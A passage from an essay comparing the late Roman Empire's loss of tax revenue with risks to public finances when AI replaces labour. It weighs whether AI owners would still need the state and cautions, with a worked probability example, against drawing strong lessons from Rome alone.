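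Governments could also try to slow the shift. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a proposal to tax technologies that replace workers, so that companies develop more tools that make workers productive. This would protect wages and the taxes on them, but only until human labour had lost most of its value, so a government would have to start early.

The difference that leaves modern states most exposed is that a government today could lose much of its tax base even if everyone paid what they owed. Valentinian could blame his lost revenue on invaders and people who did not pay.

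### Would AI owners still need the state?

Roman landowners needed an army to protect their estates, courts to settle disputes and tenants to work the land. In some ways AI owners need the state more. After imperial rule in Gaul ended, nobles still had fields and barns to bargain with, but a founder's shares are legal claims. The single share that gives Anthropic's founders half the vote would be worthless without courts to enforce it.

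AI companies also need permits, power lines and protection for buildings full of expensive chips. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift", which suggests he knows a government can take that business away. For now, the companies also depend on workers, from engineers to electricians, and on customers who mostly live on wages.

But the need for workers could shrink if AI can do their jobs. Today, investment in better machines often raises workers' pay by making them more productive. Korinek and Lockwood think it would no longer do so in an economy dominated by AI.

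Owners may also need a state, but not necessarily the one they live in. Gallic landowners accepted Gothic kings who could protect them. A company could look for courts and cheap electricity in several countries, although it would still want access to the largest markets.

The holders of extreme AI wealth could conceivably replace public protection with private guards or autonomous weapons. That seems unlikely while governments have working armies, because few would tolerate a private force able to resist them. Private arbitration is already common in business, but usually only a court can force the losing party to pay.

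A more realistic danger is that AI owners will want a state that does much less. The Roman army took about two-thirds of the budget, so a landowner who wanted protection had reason to support most state spending. Defence takes only about an eighth of American federal spending, and far more goes on pensions and healthcare. An AI owner could want strong courts and a strong army while opposing the taxes that fund nearly everything else. This would put pensioners and patients at greater risk than the state itself.

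AI owners who need the state's protection will not necessarily pay for it. Roman landowners needed the army and still had reason to let others fund it. AI owners' dependence on the state gives a government bargaining power, but the government still has to use it.

### One disputed case

Historians still disagree about why the western state failed, so people can choose the explanation that suits their argument. A critic of billionaires can cite Bernardi and a defence minister can cite Heather, but their choice of historian is not evidence about AI.

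Even if historians agreed, one case could not justify much confidence. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that very large private fortunes usually cripple public finances. The reader expects a history like Rome's, with great fortunes followed by insolvency, 60% of the time if this idea is true and 40% of the time if it is false, since invasion or bad luck could also produce such a history. Learning about Rome should raise the reader's estimate only from 20% to 27%.

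Even this increase is probably too large, because writers choose Rome for being rich, unequal and famous for collapsing. Someone who searches history for such a state will find one whether or not great fortunes were to blame. Writers are much less likely to cite the second-century Empire, which had very rich senators and a working army, as a warning.

Familiar words such as "corruption" can also make the two societies look more alike than they are. According to the text that michaelgheller reposted, apparently from Wickham, what we call corruption did not always seem so to the Roman elite, who had their own rules and etiquette for it. A senator who asked a friend to lower his tax bill may have considered this an ordinary part of friendship. A company that funds a super PAC works under written election laws and has to expect journalists to report on it.

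A better test would compare many states with very concentrated wealth, chosen without regard to whether they later became insolvent. Wickham's comparisons with Byzantium and China are a start. But few premodern states left enough tax records to measure how much their richest families paid, and no state has yet had to fund itself in an economy where AI does most of the work.
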